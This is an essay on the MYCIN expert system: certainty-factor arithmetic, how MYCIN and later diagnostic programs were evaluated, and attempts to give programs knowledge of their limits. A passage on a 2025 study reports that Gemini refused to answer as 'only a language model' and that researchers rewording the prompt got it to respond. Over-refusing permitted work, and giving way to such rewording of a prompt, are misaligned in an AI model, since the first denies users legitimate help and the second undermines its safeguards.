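Heckerman proved that the 1975 definition of a certainty factor (CF) and the combining function did not describe the same quantity. His counterexample starts with a hypothesis that has a probability of 0.4, one piece of evidence with a CF of 0.7, and another with a CF of -0.5.

If the favourable evidence comes first, the definition raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.82, and the unfavourable evidence then halves it to 0.41. If the unfavourable evidence comes first, it halves the probability to 0.2, and the favourable evidence then raises it to 0.76. The same two facts make the hypothesis either somewhat unlikely or quite likely, depending on which one the doctor types first. MYCIN's revised function combines the two CFs, 0.7 and -0.5, into 0.4 in either order. Under the definition, a CF of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.64, which matches neither answer.

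The trouble comes from measuring favourable evidence by the distance left to certainty and unfavourable evidence by the distance left to zero. Heckerman's remedy was to keep the properties that the builders had wanted CFs to have, such as not depending on order, and look for a definition that fitted them. He found that any such definition had to be based on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With a ratio of L, the formula

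CF = (L - 1) / L when L is at least 1, and L - 1 when it is less

reproduces MYCIN's revised combining function exactly. In the example, the CFs correspond to ratios of 3.33 and 0.5. These multiply to 1.67, which converts back to a CF of 0.4 and takes the hypothesis from 0.4 to about 0.53, whatever the order.

This partly vindicated MYCIN. The numbers its combining function produced had a consistent meaning, though not the published one. That meaning requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Independence when the hypothesis is false is very hard to satisfy if there are more than two possible answers. "Not *E. coli*", for example, covers all the other organisms, and every new finding changes their relative probabilities. The simple Bayesian programs that MYCIN's builders had wanted to improve on assumed independence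 only within each disease, a weaker requirement.

Heckerman could not rescue the chaining function in the same way, because no probabilistic reading fits it. He recommended replacing it.

### Why uncertain rules do not stand alone

Writing knowledge as rules was attractive because a builder could add or remove one rule without touching the others. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1988), pointed out that this claim combines the idea that the program will still run after someone changes a rule with the separate idea that the remaining rules will still be correct.

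Both hold for rules of logic. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and no further fact about the lines will change that. Only the first holds for uncertain rules. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), Heckerman and Horvitz use three jars of jelly beans to explain why. One jar contains a black bean and a white bean, another two white beans, and the third two black beans. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw a bean, look at it and put it back.

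If your first bean is black, your belief that you have the mixed jar should stay at one in three, so the CF for "black, therefore mixed jar" should be 0. But if you have already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that you have the mixed jar, and the CF should be 1. A rule can hold only one CF. You could write a separate rule for every sequence of draws, but you would soon have a great many rules, which would hide how simple the problem is.

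In their other example, a neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. The alarm is strong evidence of a burglary. On the way home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm, so a burglary is now much less likely. In a rule-based program, the rule linking the alarm to a burglary would keep its full strength unless someone had written further rules for an alarm combined with an earthquake.

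Holmes knew that earthquakes set off alarms, but a program with no rule about earthquakes would keep treating the alarm as strong evidence of a burglary. A missing rule therefore omits one explanation and leaves the evidence for the others looking stronger than it is.

MYCIN's builders acknowledged in their retrospective that many of their rules were not independent in this sense. Clancey admitted in his 1976 memo that he had assumed for too long that a rule must be modular because it looked like a discrete object. Aikins had asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making Yu's system perform worse. Yu replied that adding a rule was easy but justifying it was not, and that things became difficult when the program then started to recommend incorrect treatment.

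### Why MYCIN did well anyway

MYCIN gave good advice despite the many faults in its arithmetic, and an experiment that Clancey and Greg Cooper ran in 1979 helps to explain why. They ran the ten cases from the formal evaluation of the meningitis rules repeatedly, rounding the rules' CFs to coarser and coarser scales. MYCIN's usual scale had 1,000 steps. With five steps, every positive CF became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With two, it became 0, 0.5 or 1, so a rule with a CF of 0.2 dropped out and one with a CF of 0.3 rose to 0.5.

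| Steps in the scale | Cases (of 10) with a different list of organisms | Cases (of 10) with a different treatment as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The cases in the last column are also counted in the column before it, so at the coarsest scale nine of the ten cases produced a different list of organisms, but only three produced a different treatment. The ten-step scale could not represent values such as 0.05 and 0.15, which the team had argued about in 1976, yet nine cases came out exactly as before.

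Ten cases is a small sample, and fewer lists of organisms changed with four steps than with five, which shows how much a single case can matter. Still, precise CFs made little difference to MYCIN's recommendations for these patients.

The builders offer several reasons why the model worked in MYCIN. Chains of rules were short and conditions often held with full certainty, so there were few multiplications to compound errors. For all but a few important questions, often only one rule reached a given conclusion, so the combining function was not used. Treatment was more stable than diagnosis because one drug can work against many organisms. Adams also credited the short chains and simple hypotheses, and warned that the model could not do as well in many other fields. The builders accepted that there would have been reason to doubt the model if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis.

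CFs can also be defended on more general grounds. *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages* (1992) cites earlier research showing that, under certain independence assumptions, CFs rank hypotheses in the same order as a more openly probabilistic method. A program that only needs to rank hypotheses can tolerate numbers that are wrong in other respects. Heckerman, a leading critic of the model, thought that detailed handling of uncertainty was perhaps not critical to MYCIN's performance. Shortliffe came to accept much of the criticism. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, describes the model's theoretical and practical limits and recommends belief networks, which are grounded in probability theory, as a promising alternative.

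I think the defence succeeds, but the experiment has no bearing on unfamiliar cases. All ten patients had come from the evaluation of the meningitis rules. If a program's advice barely changes when someone rounds all its CFs to the nearest fifth, that advice must depend mostly on the rules, and the program has no rules for a disease it doesn't list.

### What went into each number

Even a perfect combining function would have depended on the CFs that experts supplied, and a single CF could stand for several things at once. Some CFs came from published statistics, such as those linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis. Most combined a judgement of how likely an organism was with a judgement of what would happen if the program missed it, as with the extra weight for *Pseudomonas* in burned patients.

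A CF could also reflect the author's doubts about the rule, which the builders described as how "flaky" it was. A value of 0.2 might mean that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly exact 20%, or that the author thought there was some connection but was only 20% sure of it. An author who was 90% certain that the strength of an association was 0.5 had no way to record both figures.

MYCIN also did not usually distinguish between the kinds of connection a rule could describe. *Major Lessons* lists several, including chance associations (left-handed people might happen to have had more *E. coli* infections at one hospital), causes (streptomycin can cause deafness) and definitions (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods). The definition holds for any patient, but the association with left-handedness might not hold at another hospital. MYCIN stored all of these connections in the same form,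 so it could not give chance associations less weight when a patient was unusual.

Probability, danger and doubt about a rule are all worth knowing, but the rule's author had settled them before the patient arrived. During the consultation, the system determined which rules applied and how sure the doctor was of each answer. A doctor who was unsure whether an organism grew in clumps could lower the certainty of that fact. If the patient did not resemble the ones the rules' authors had in mind, there was no corresponding way to lower the certainty of the rules.

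The likelihood ratio shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a finding occurs in 80% of patients infected with an organism and in 10% of the other patients an expert usually sees. The ratio is 8, and the CF is 0.875. A hospital then starts using the program, but many of its patients have a viral illness that is not on the program's list, and the same finding occurs in 60% of those without the organism. The ratio there is only 1.33, so the CF should be 0.25, but MYCIN would still use the rule's original 0.875.

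## Why did expert-level test results not expose the brittleness?

MYCIN's builders formally tested its advice three times, using only patients with kinds of infection the program covered. The good results showed how well MYCIN advised on cases inside its field, but not how it would handle cases outside it.

### Two early tests

*The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the builders' retrospective, describes MYCIN's early tests. For his 1974 dissertation, Shortliffe asked five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford to review the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. In the mid-1970s the team ran a similar test with ten specialists, half of them from other centres. In both tests, most of the reviewers approved the advice in about 75% of cases. This disappointed the builders, who had wanted 90% before any doctor used the program on patients.

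They could not tell whether the shortfall came from faults in the program or from disagreements among specialists. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and some seem to have held this against it. One doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

### The blinded meningitis test

In the third test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) concealed which prescriptions came from MYCIN and which came from people. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. In six of the ten, a smear of the spinal fluid had shown no organism. The researchers ran MYCIN on a detailed summary of each case, without changing the program.

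The researchers gave the same summaries to five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. All eight could use textbooks and take as long as they liked, and they could name laboratory tests to order instead of prescribing a drug. Together with MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patient had actually received, this gave ten prescriptions for each case.

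Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a uniform format, and the specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. For each case they first wrote down their own recommendation, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

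| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
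| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest with 65%, against a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. It beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, but it clearly performed at their level. It also missed no treatable organism and prescribed sparingly. The doctors who had treated the patients missed none either, but they used two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

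MYCIN probably received some lower ratings because it prescribed sparingly. In all three cases where it failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and half or more of the evaluators wanted two drugs. These disagreements were about how many possible bacteria to treat for before the laboratory results arrived, and they do not suggest that MYCIN had misdiagnosed the illness.

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student on the project, reanalysed the ratings later in 1979, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports the results. Any two evaluators disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. In 37 of the 800 ratings, an evaluator was inconsistent, for example by rejecting a treatment identical to their own recommendation. When Letsinger scored the evaluators' own recommendations by their colleagues' judgements, the average was about 70%, so 65% was close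 to what leading specialists could expect from each other.

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small number, but added that MYCIN had also done well in less formal testing on several hundred other meningitis cases. The evidence that it could match specialists on difficult meningitis cases was therefore fairly strong.

### What the meningitis cases left out

All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the study could not test whether MYCIN would recognise a case outside its scope. The viral cases came closest to such a test, because the right treatment for them might be no drug. But the builders had added viral meningitis to the program's knowledge, so MYCIN could reach "no treatment needed" by applying its rules, which does not show that it could recognise an illness it had no rules for.

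Yu and colleagues chose the cases by hand because consecutive or random meningitis patients might have been too similar to test the full range of the program's or the doctors' knowledge. This makes sense for comparing prescribers on meningitis, but the physician who chose the cases was reading old records in which the final diagnosis was already settled. A doctor on a ward sees someone with a fever and a bad headache, and first has to work out whether it is meningitis.

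The researchers also gave reasons for MYCIN's success. They quoted a maxim among physicians that "One has to think of the disease to recognize it", and said that this was no problem for the program. Once somebody had added a rare disease to its knowledge base, the disease stayed available to the program. This was an advantage over a tired doctor, who might forget it, but it did not help with a disease that nobody had added.

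The builders' standard of correctness made such omissions harder to see. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives a hypothetical case in which MYCIN recommends drugs for four likely bacteria, and the laboratory then grows a fifth that surprises even the experts. The builders counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both turned out to be wrong. This is fair, because nobody can be expected to know a laboratory result in advance, but it means that the study compared only prescriptions. A specialist who chose the same drugs as MYCIN, but thought that something about the patient did not fit and planned to look again in the morning, would have received the same rating as MYCIN.

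### McCarthy's cholera, amniotic fluid and Legionella cases

McCarthy tested MYCIN informally by giving it cases that its builders were unlikely to have tried. He told it that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines. By his account, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before the two weeks ended.

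Cholera kills through loss of fluid. The 1983 text of McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* points out that the fluid loss continues while the antibiotic is working, and that researchers had no convenient way to represent two simultaneous processes. MYCIN did not represent either process over time. Its rules linked facts about a patient to a treatment without predicting what would happen to the patient afterwards.

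The program accepted the bacterium's name, so the doctor got no warning that the case was out of scope. The advice would also have passed one of the two tests Yu and colleagues applied to prescriptions, whether the drug would work against the organism responsible. An evaluation that scores only the choice of antibiotic can therefore give full marks to advice that would let the patient die.

MYCIN accepted amniotic fluid from a male patient because it had no rule connecting the site of a culture with the patient's sex. McCarthy's working notes, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), describe this as a bug that someone could fix without much difficulty by changing some rules and adding another. But that person would first have to read part of the program, whereas you could correct a human assistant by saying that only pregnant women have amniotic fluid.

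This case was also unusual because the information was false. In a footnote to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders called McCarthy's test malicious but admitted that users without medical training, including one of the builders, had found similar bugs through "sheer ignorance of medicine". They knew of no safeguard against malice or ignorance. The blinded evaluation would not have found this kind of fault, because its summaries described real patients.

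The gap over Legionella, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, appeared because medical knowledge had advanced. Yu and colleagues had listed being up to date among MYCIN's strengths and credited this to frequent additions to its knowledge base. But the team had already retired that knowledge base by the time the article came out in 1979. A good test result measures a program's performance on the day of the test, and a program with no new rules gradually becomes less suited to new patients.

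McCarthy himself gave the obvious reply, that a competent doctor would not be misled. He assumed that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea in cholera. In his notes, he called the amniotic fluid bug irrelevant in practice because "the user presumably knows better". He also considered whether MYCIN needs to detect absurdities such as pregnant two-year-old boys, and answered "Probably not." When asked about this after the lecture, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own.

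The reply is convincing for the first two cases, since any doctor knows that cholera patients need fluids and that men do not have amniotic fluid. It is much weaker for Legionella. A doctor who had never come across the disease would have no reason to notice that MYCIN had not considered it, and doctors consult a specialist because they expect to be missing something.

McCarthy chose his cases to make MYCIN fail, so they cannot show how often it would have failed in a hospital. The formal studies measured how often it gave good advice, but only for patients whose illnesses were within its field. Nobody measured how often it would have given doctors bad advice about other patients.

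### INTERNIST-1 and the cases its builders rejected

The builders of INTERNIST-1, at the University of Pittsburgh, had to deal with this problem more openly. Their program was meant to diagnose the whole of internal medicine, and they knew it was unfinished. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that after 15 person-years of work the program had profiles of over 500 diseases, which they estimated to be 70–75% of the major diagnoses.

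INTERNIST-1 scored every disease that could explain at least one of the patient's findings. A disease gained points for each finding it explained, from 1 for a very nonspecific finding to 80 for one that occurs only in that disease. It lost points for expected findings that were absent, and up to 40 points for each finding it left unexplained.

MYCIN had nothing like this last penalty. If even the highest-scoring disease on the list left several important findings unexplained, its score would be low, and the doctor might have taken that as a sign that the right disease was missing. The sign would have been unreliable, because the patient might have had two diseases, each explaining some of the findings. But INTERNIST-1 ignored the absolute score when making a diagnosis. It compared the leading disease only with its competitors, which were roughly the diseases that would explain the same findings,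 and diagnosed the leader if it was at least 90 points ahead. If the leader had no competitors, the program diagnosed it immediately.

Suppose the leading disease scores 300 and its nearest competitor 250. Both fit the patient well, but the program asks more questions because the lead is only 50 points. If the leader scores 20 and its competitor -75 for another patient, the program gives a diagnosis because the lead is 95 points, even though neither disease fits well.

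INTERNIST-1 deferred the diagnosis if it ran out of useful questions and no disease scored far enough ahead of the others. It then listed the candidates in order of score and reported that it could not decide between them. This was a form of abstention, but only for uncertainty among diseases in its knowledge base. If the patient's real disease was not there, the program would defer only if the wrong candidates happened to have similar scores.

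To test the program, Miller and his co-authors used case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each, an expert discusses a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital before learning the pathologists' findings. The researchers read the final diagnoses first and rejected every case with a major diagnosis that was missing from the knowledge base. The program could not make such a diagnosis, so they thought the case "would not be a fair test". This left 19 of the 42 cases they had reviewed, about as many as they had expected. If each patient has three major diagnoses, and the knowledge base covers 75% of all diagnoses, it will cover all three in about 42% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

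The 19 remaining cases had 43 major diagnoses between them.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital's doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

If INTERNIST-1 deferred a diagnosis but had the right disease at the top of its list, the diagnosis counted as correct but tentative. Of its 22 definite diagnoses, 17 (77%) were correct, compared with 8 of its 14 tentative ones (57%), so a doctor would have had reason to trust the definite diagnoses more. But the knowledge base contained all the major diagnoses in these cases, and there is no reason to expect definite diagnoses to be 77% correct in cases where a major diagnosis was missing from it.

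Miller and colleagues openly reported the program's errors and concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. Its most common error, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once it had diagnosed a disease, it treated that disease as the explanation for every finding in the disease's profile and ignored those findings from then on. In one case, it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. Low potassium can help trigger hepatic encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The program also could not reverse a diagnosis when contradictory evidence appeared later.

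This fault would probably have been worse when a patient's disease was missing from the program's list. The program would have attributed some of the findings to a listed disease that shared them, leaving fewer unexplained findings to raise suspicion. The 23 rejected cases would have been a good test of this, because the researchers knew that each contained at least one disease the program could not name. They could have run these cases separately and counted how often the program deferred and how often it gave a wrong diagnosis.

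Rejecting the cases was reasonable for a study of how well the program reasoned with the knowledge it had. But a doctor cannot reject patients this way, because doing so requires knowing the diagnosis beforehand. The researchers estimated that more than half of patients as complicated as these would have had a major disease that was not in the program.

### Four commercial systems in 1994

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, all then on sale. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each system produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case.

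The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the system. On average, the experts considered only 19% to 37% of a system's suggestions relevant. But each system also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. Berner and colleagues concluded that the systems were suitable for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. In *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, an editorial in the same issue, Kassirer (1994) gave the field a grade of C.

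Unlike in the INTERNIST-1 evaluation, the researchers in this study kept cases whose diagnosis was not in a system's knowledge base. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, returned to the same 105 cases and recorded whether each system's knowledge base contained the diagnosis. The systems did significantly better on cases whose diagnosis was in their knowledge base.

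Keeping these cases gives a more realistic picture of what a buyer would get. But it treats a gap in the system's knowledge like any other missed diagnosis. A system that listed unsuitable diseases scored no worse for correctness than one that warned the doctor it had found nothing suitable.

The 1996 analysis also found that the number of suggested diagnoses was not related to whether the correct one was among them. A doctor therefore could not take an unusually long or short list as a sign that the system had no good explanation for a case.

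The relevance score came closest to penalizing bad answers, since every unreasonable suggestion lowered it. But it could not distinguish gaps in a system's knowledge from poor ranking. A system could have the right disease in its knowledge base but list it among dozens of bad suggestions, or lack the disease and still suggest several that an expert would want to consider. Developers also had little reason to shorten the lists. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that such systems emphasize including the correct disease more than leaving out the wrong ones.

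### DXplain against language models

DXplain is still in use, and by the time of its most recent comparison it had more than 2,680 disease profiles. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025, *JAMA Network Open*) compared it with ChatGPT 4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. As far as the researchers knew, none of the cases had been published, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

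The language models could read the case as written, but DXplain still needed its findings in a controlled vocabulary, as MYCIN had. Three physicians therefore marked up each case, and two of the researchers translated the findings that at least two physicians had identified into DXplain's vocabulary. The researchers compared the first 25 diagnoses from each system. A system earned five points if the correct diagnosis was in its top five, four if it was in the next five, and so on down to one point, with zero if it was not in the top 25.

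With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 26 cases (72%), ChatGPT in 23 (64%) and Gemini in 21 (58%). Without them, the figures were 56%, 42% and 39%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The language models were early 2024 versions that much stronger ones have since replaced, so the scores are a poor guide to what ChatGPT and Gemini can do now. The scoring method is more informative here.

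All 36 diagnoses were in DXplain's knowledge base so, as in the INTERNIST-1 study, the test included no patient whose disease the system could not name. The knowledge base did have smaller gaps. In one of the nine cases DXplain missed, the disease's profile lacked an important laboratory finding. In another, the profile of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, counted weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis.

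The scoring gave no credit for declining to diagnose. The prompt told the language models to list at least 25 diagnoses, and 25 wrong ones scored the same as none, so holding back had no advantage. In one case that DXplain missed, the patient had bleeding around the brain but none of the classic signs. The illness had lasted unusually long, and a scan was reported as showing no bleeding. A careful consultant might have said that the evidence did not support a diagnosis and asked for more tests, but that answer would have scored zero.

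Halfway through its cases, one system, Gemini, replied that it was only a language model and could not provide a response. Feldman and colleagues changed the opening of the prompt to "To the best of your ability as a language model", and it answered. They had good reason to work around the reply, which looks more like a general refusal to give medical advice than a judgement about the patient. But their design would have treated a well-founded abstention the same way.

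Another study left abstentions out of the score. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* compared several online diagnostic aids on 30 cases. One of them, Buoy, offered no diagnosis in nine cases and only advised on what to do next. The researchers scored it on the other 21, and it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 11 of them, or 52%. Counting the nine as failures would have lowered this to 37%. Neither figure shows whether Buoy was right to withhold a diagnosis in those nine cases. Some tests of language models now reward abstention directly, but the medical comparisons did not.

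### What a test of limits would have needed

*The Problem of Evaluation* sets out nine stages in the life of an expert system, from first design to general release. The fourth stage is formal performance testing, meant to show that a system can handle almost any problem in its own field. Trials with ordinary users come later, and the sixth stage is an extended period of use in a real setting, where unexpected patients would start to appear. When MYCIN's builders wrote this, few systems had reached even the fourth stage, and MYCIN never went beyond it. Under this plan, the first serious test of a system's limits would have come after doctors had started using it.

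To expose the brittleness earlier, a test would have needed patients with illnesses outside the program's field. For MYCIN, the researchers could have selected patients by their symptoms on arrival, such as fever and headache, instead of by their final diagnosis. Some would have had meningitis, and others would have had illnesses the program did not cover. The evaluators would have presented all the cases together, without labelling which ones were outside the field.

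A test for brittleness would also have needed deliberate gaps in the program's knowledge. The INTERNIST-1 team already had 23 suitable cases. MYCIN's builders could have taken a case the program handled well, deleted everything in the knowledge base about the organism responsible, and run the case again. Comparing the two consultations would have shown whether anything in the output changed besides the name of the organism. The test should also have included some mistaken or impossible answers of the kind McCarthy typed in, preferably from doctors who had not helped to build the system.

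To expose the brittleness, a test would have to accept "This case is outside my field" as an answer from the human prescribers as well as from the program. Specialists also misjudge what they know, and without their results nobody would know what standard to expect of a machine.

The scoring would then have to count both kinds of patient. Suppose researchers add ten out-of-scope patients to ten ordinary ones. Program A advises on all 20, and its advice is acceptable for seven, all of them ordinary. Program B declines to advise on two ordinary patients and eight out-of-scope ones, and its advice is acceptable for six, all of them ordinary. On the ordinary patients alone, A scores higher, seven to six. Across all 20 patients, 7 of A's 20 recommendations are acceptable (35%), compared with 6 of B's 10 (60%). The researchers should also report that B declined to advise on two patients within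 its scope.

MYCIN's builders could have predicted without a test that it would do badly on the out-of-scope patients. They could not have predicted how much harm its advice would do, so the evaluators would have needed to rate that as well. An unnecessary course of penicillin for a patient with a virus is usually a small mistake, while giving a cholera patient only tetracycline could be fatal.

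## Could a system be given knowledge of its own limits?

Testing MYCIN on patients outside its scope would have shown its builders where its advice went wrong, but the tests would not have helped a doctor during a consultation, because the program itself would not have changed. To decline a case, MYCIN would have needed stored knowledge about its own knowledge, which its builders called meta-level knowledge.

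Researchers gave MYCIN some knowledge of its own limits. In the mid-1970s Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS, a companion program that kept descriptions of MYCIN's rules. *Meta-Level Knowledge* (Davis and Buchanan, 1977) says that the main use of such descriptions was to enable a program to "know what it knows". TEIRESIAS did this in a limited sense. It could summarise the rules MYCIN had, but that gave it little information about the rules MYCIN lacked.

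### How TEIRESIAS checked a new rule

TEIRESIAS was meant to let a medical expert correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer's help. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a session from December 1975 in which Davis deleted a rule to create an error and then played the expert.

MYCIN concluded that the patient had a blood infection, probably caused by *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert said that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS searched the record of the consultation and traced the *Pseudomonas* conclusion to a rule that applied only if the organism's category was unknown. The expert said MYCIN should have been able to work out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

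TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that could have established this category and marked the condition where each had failed. The expert said both rules were correct, so a rule had to be missing. He or she then typed one in. Under the new rule, if the patient had this kind of blood infection and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae.

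Before accepting the new rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with a rule model, a statistical summary of the existing rules on the same topic. In this case there were six, all for assigning organisms to categories. The model recorded which attributes the rules usually mentioned and which tended to appear together, with a number for the strength of each pattern. The stain and the shape of the organism each scored 3.83. Rules that mentioned the site of the sample and the type of infection also tended to mention the portal of entry, the route by which the organism had entered the body, but this pattern was weaker, at 1.23.

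The new rule included the site and the infection but not the portal of entry. TEIRESIAS pointed this out and offered to write the missing condition. When the expert agreed, it suggested the gut, because the expert had given that answer for this patient. Davis calls this a plausible guess, since the right condition might have been broader. The expert accepted it, and TEIRESIAS ran the consultation again. MYCIN now listed *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, as the expert had wanted.

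This was impressive help, and the expert might not have thought of the portal of entry without it. But TEIRESIAS had found only that one rule differed from six others. It could not determine whether the pattern in those six reflected medicine or coincidence. Davis also warned that if the existing rules were wrong or unrepresentative, the program might "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

TEIRESIAS also relied on the expert to notice that the diagnosis was wrong. It prompted the expert to check whether the organisms on the list were correct, and the expert answered that they were not. A doctor who had come to MYCIN for advice might well have accepted the list.

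### Finding topics with few rules

Davis did try to show experts where the knowledge base was weak. TEIRESIAS scored each rule model by the number of rules behind it and the strength of their conclusions, then ranked the models from weakest to strongest. An expert could ask the program where it needed more rules. In Davis's example, it replied that it had only two rules for identifying enterococcus and prompted the expert for another. The expert declined, so it moved on to infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, which also had two rules, and the expert began to type in a new one.

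Davis acknowledged that having few rules on a topic does not always mean there is a gap. Three or four rules might cover everything there is to know about one subject, while a hundred might not be enough for another. The ranking also left out the topics with the least coverage, those with one rule or none, because TEIRESIAS needed at least two rules to build a model.

A program could easily list every term in its vocabulary that had no rules, but this would not be much better. The list would have included most of MYCIN's organisms, although the program's tables covered them. Davis gives the simpler example of the patient's name, which no rule could deduce or needs to. There appeared to be "no easy ways" to work out what was missing from the knowledge base using only the information stored in it. The list would also have missed *Legionella*, which was not in the vocabulary at all.

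I think the ranking could still have been useful in consultations. Davis offered it to the experts building the knowledge base, but MYCIN could also have shown a doctor that a diagnosis relied on a topic with only two rules. That would have revealed some knowledge gaps. It would have helped less when MYCIN misdiagnosed a viral illness as a common bacterial infection, because the topics it used might have had plenty of rules.

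### Rules about rules

TEIRESIAS also let MYCIN use meta-level knowledge, written as meta-rules, during a consultation. Meta-rules had the same IF–THEN form as the medical rules, but their conclusions were about other rules. For example, if the infection was a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule's conclusion was that MYCIN should try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before those mentioning gram-positive rods. After collecting the rules relevant to a goal, MYCIN checked for meta-rules about that goal and used them to reorder or shorten the list.

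Davis and Buchanan designed meta-rules to judge whether a rule was likely to be useful, not whether it was valid. One of their examples discarded rules that would probably fail after a lot of computation. Meta-rules also seem a natural place to store knowledge of limits. Someone could have written one telling MYCIN to ignore its rules about bacteria if the illness was probably viral. But if a rule was invalid in some situation, Davis and Buchanan thought it might make more sense to add a condition to the rule itself.

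That keeps the knowledge tidy, but the rule's author has to foresee every situation in which the rule fails. Writing a meta-rule about validity would have required the same foresight. The design allowed any number of levels, with meta-rules about meta-rules, but somebody had to write the rules at every level.

MYCIN had little need for meta-rules. They were meant to save effort when a program had too many rules to try, and MYCIN had time to try all the relevant ones. *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter of the builders' retrospective, estimates that MYCIN ran about 50 rules per second and needed to process no more than 25 between questions. The builders therefore gained little experience of how meta-rules would work in practice.

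### Checking for missing combinations

Another approach was to search the rules for gaps before anyone used the program. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program that advised on treatment for cancer patients in clinical trials. The checker took all the rules that set a particular value, such as the dose of one drug in one drug combination, and found every condition they used. It then made a table of all the possible combinations of those conditions and looked up which rules applied to each.

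In their example, the rules for a dose of the drug cytoxan used three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. This made eight possible combinations. The checker found two rules that gave different doses for the same combination, and two others that duplicated each other. It found no rule for two of the eight combinations. It wrote out the conditions of a missing rule in English and left the dose blank for an expert to fill in.

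The method suited ONCOCIN because its values were always certain, so each patient fitted exactly one row of the table. In a system like MYCIN, which could assign partial certainty to several values of an attribute at once, one patient could fit several rows. An expert also had to review the results, because some combinations of values, such as male and pregnant, make no sense. One such combination led the team to realise that several yes-or-no attributes were really different values of a single attribute.

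The checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, which made it more useful for finding gaps than TEIRESIAS's ranking. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) develops the idea further and reports using a similar program, CHECK, on a wide variety of knowledge bases.

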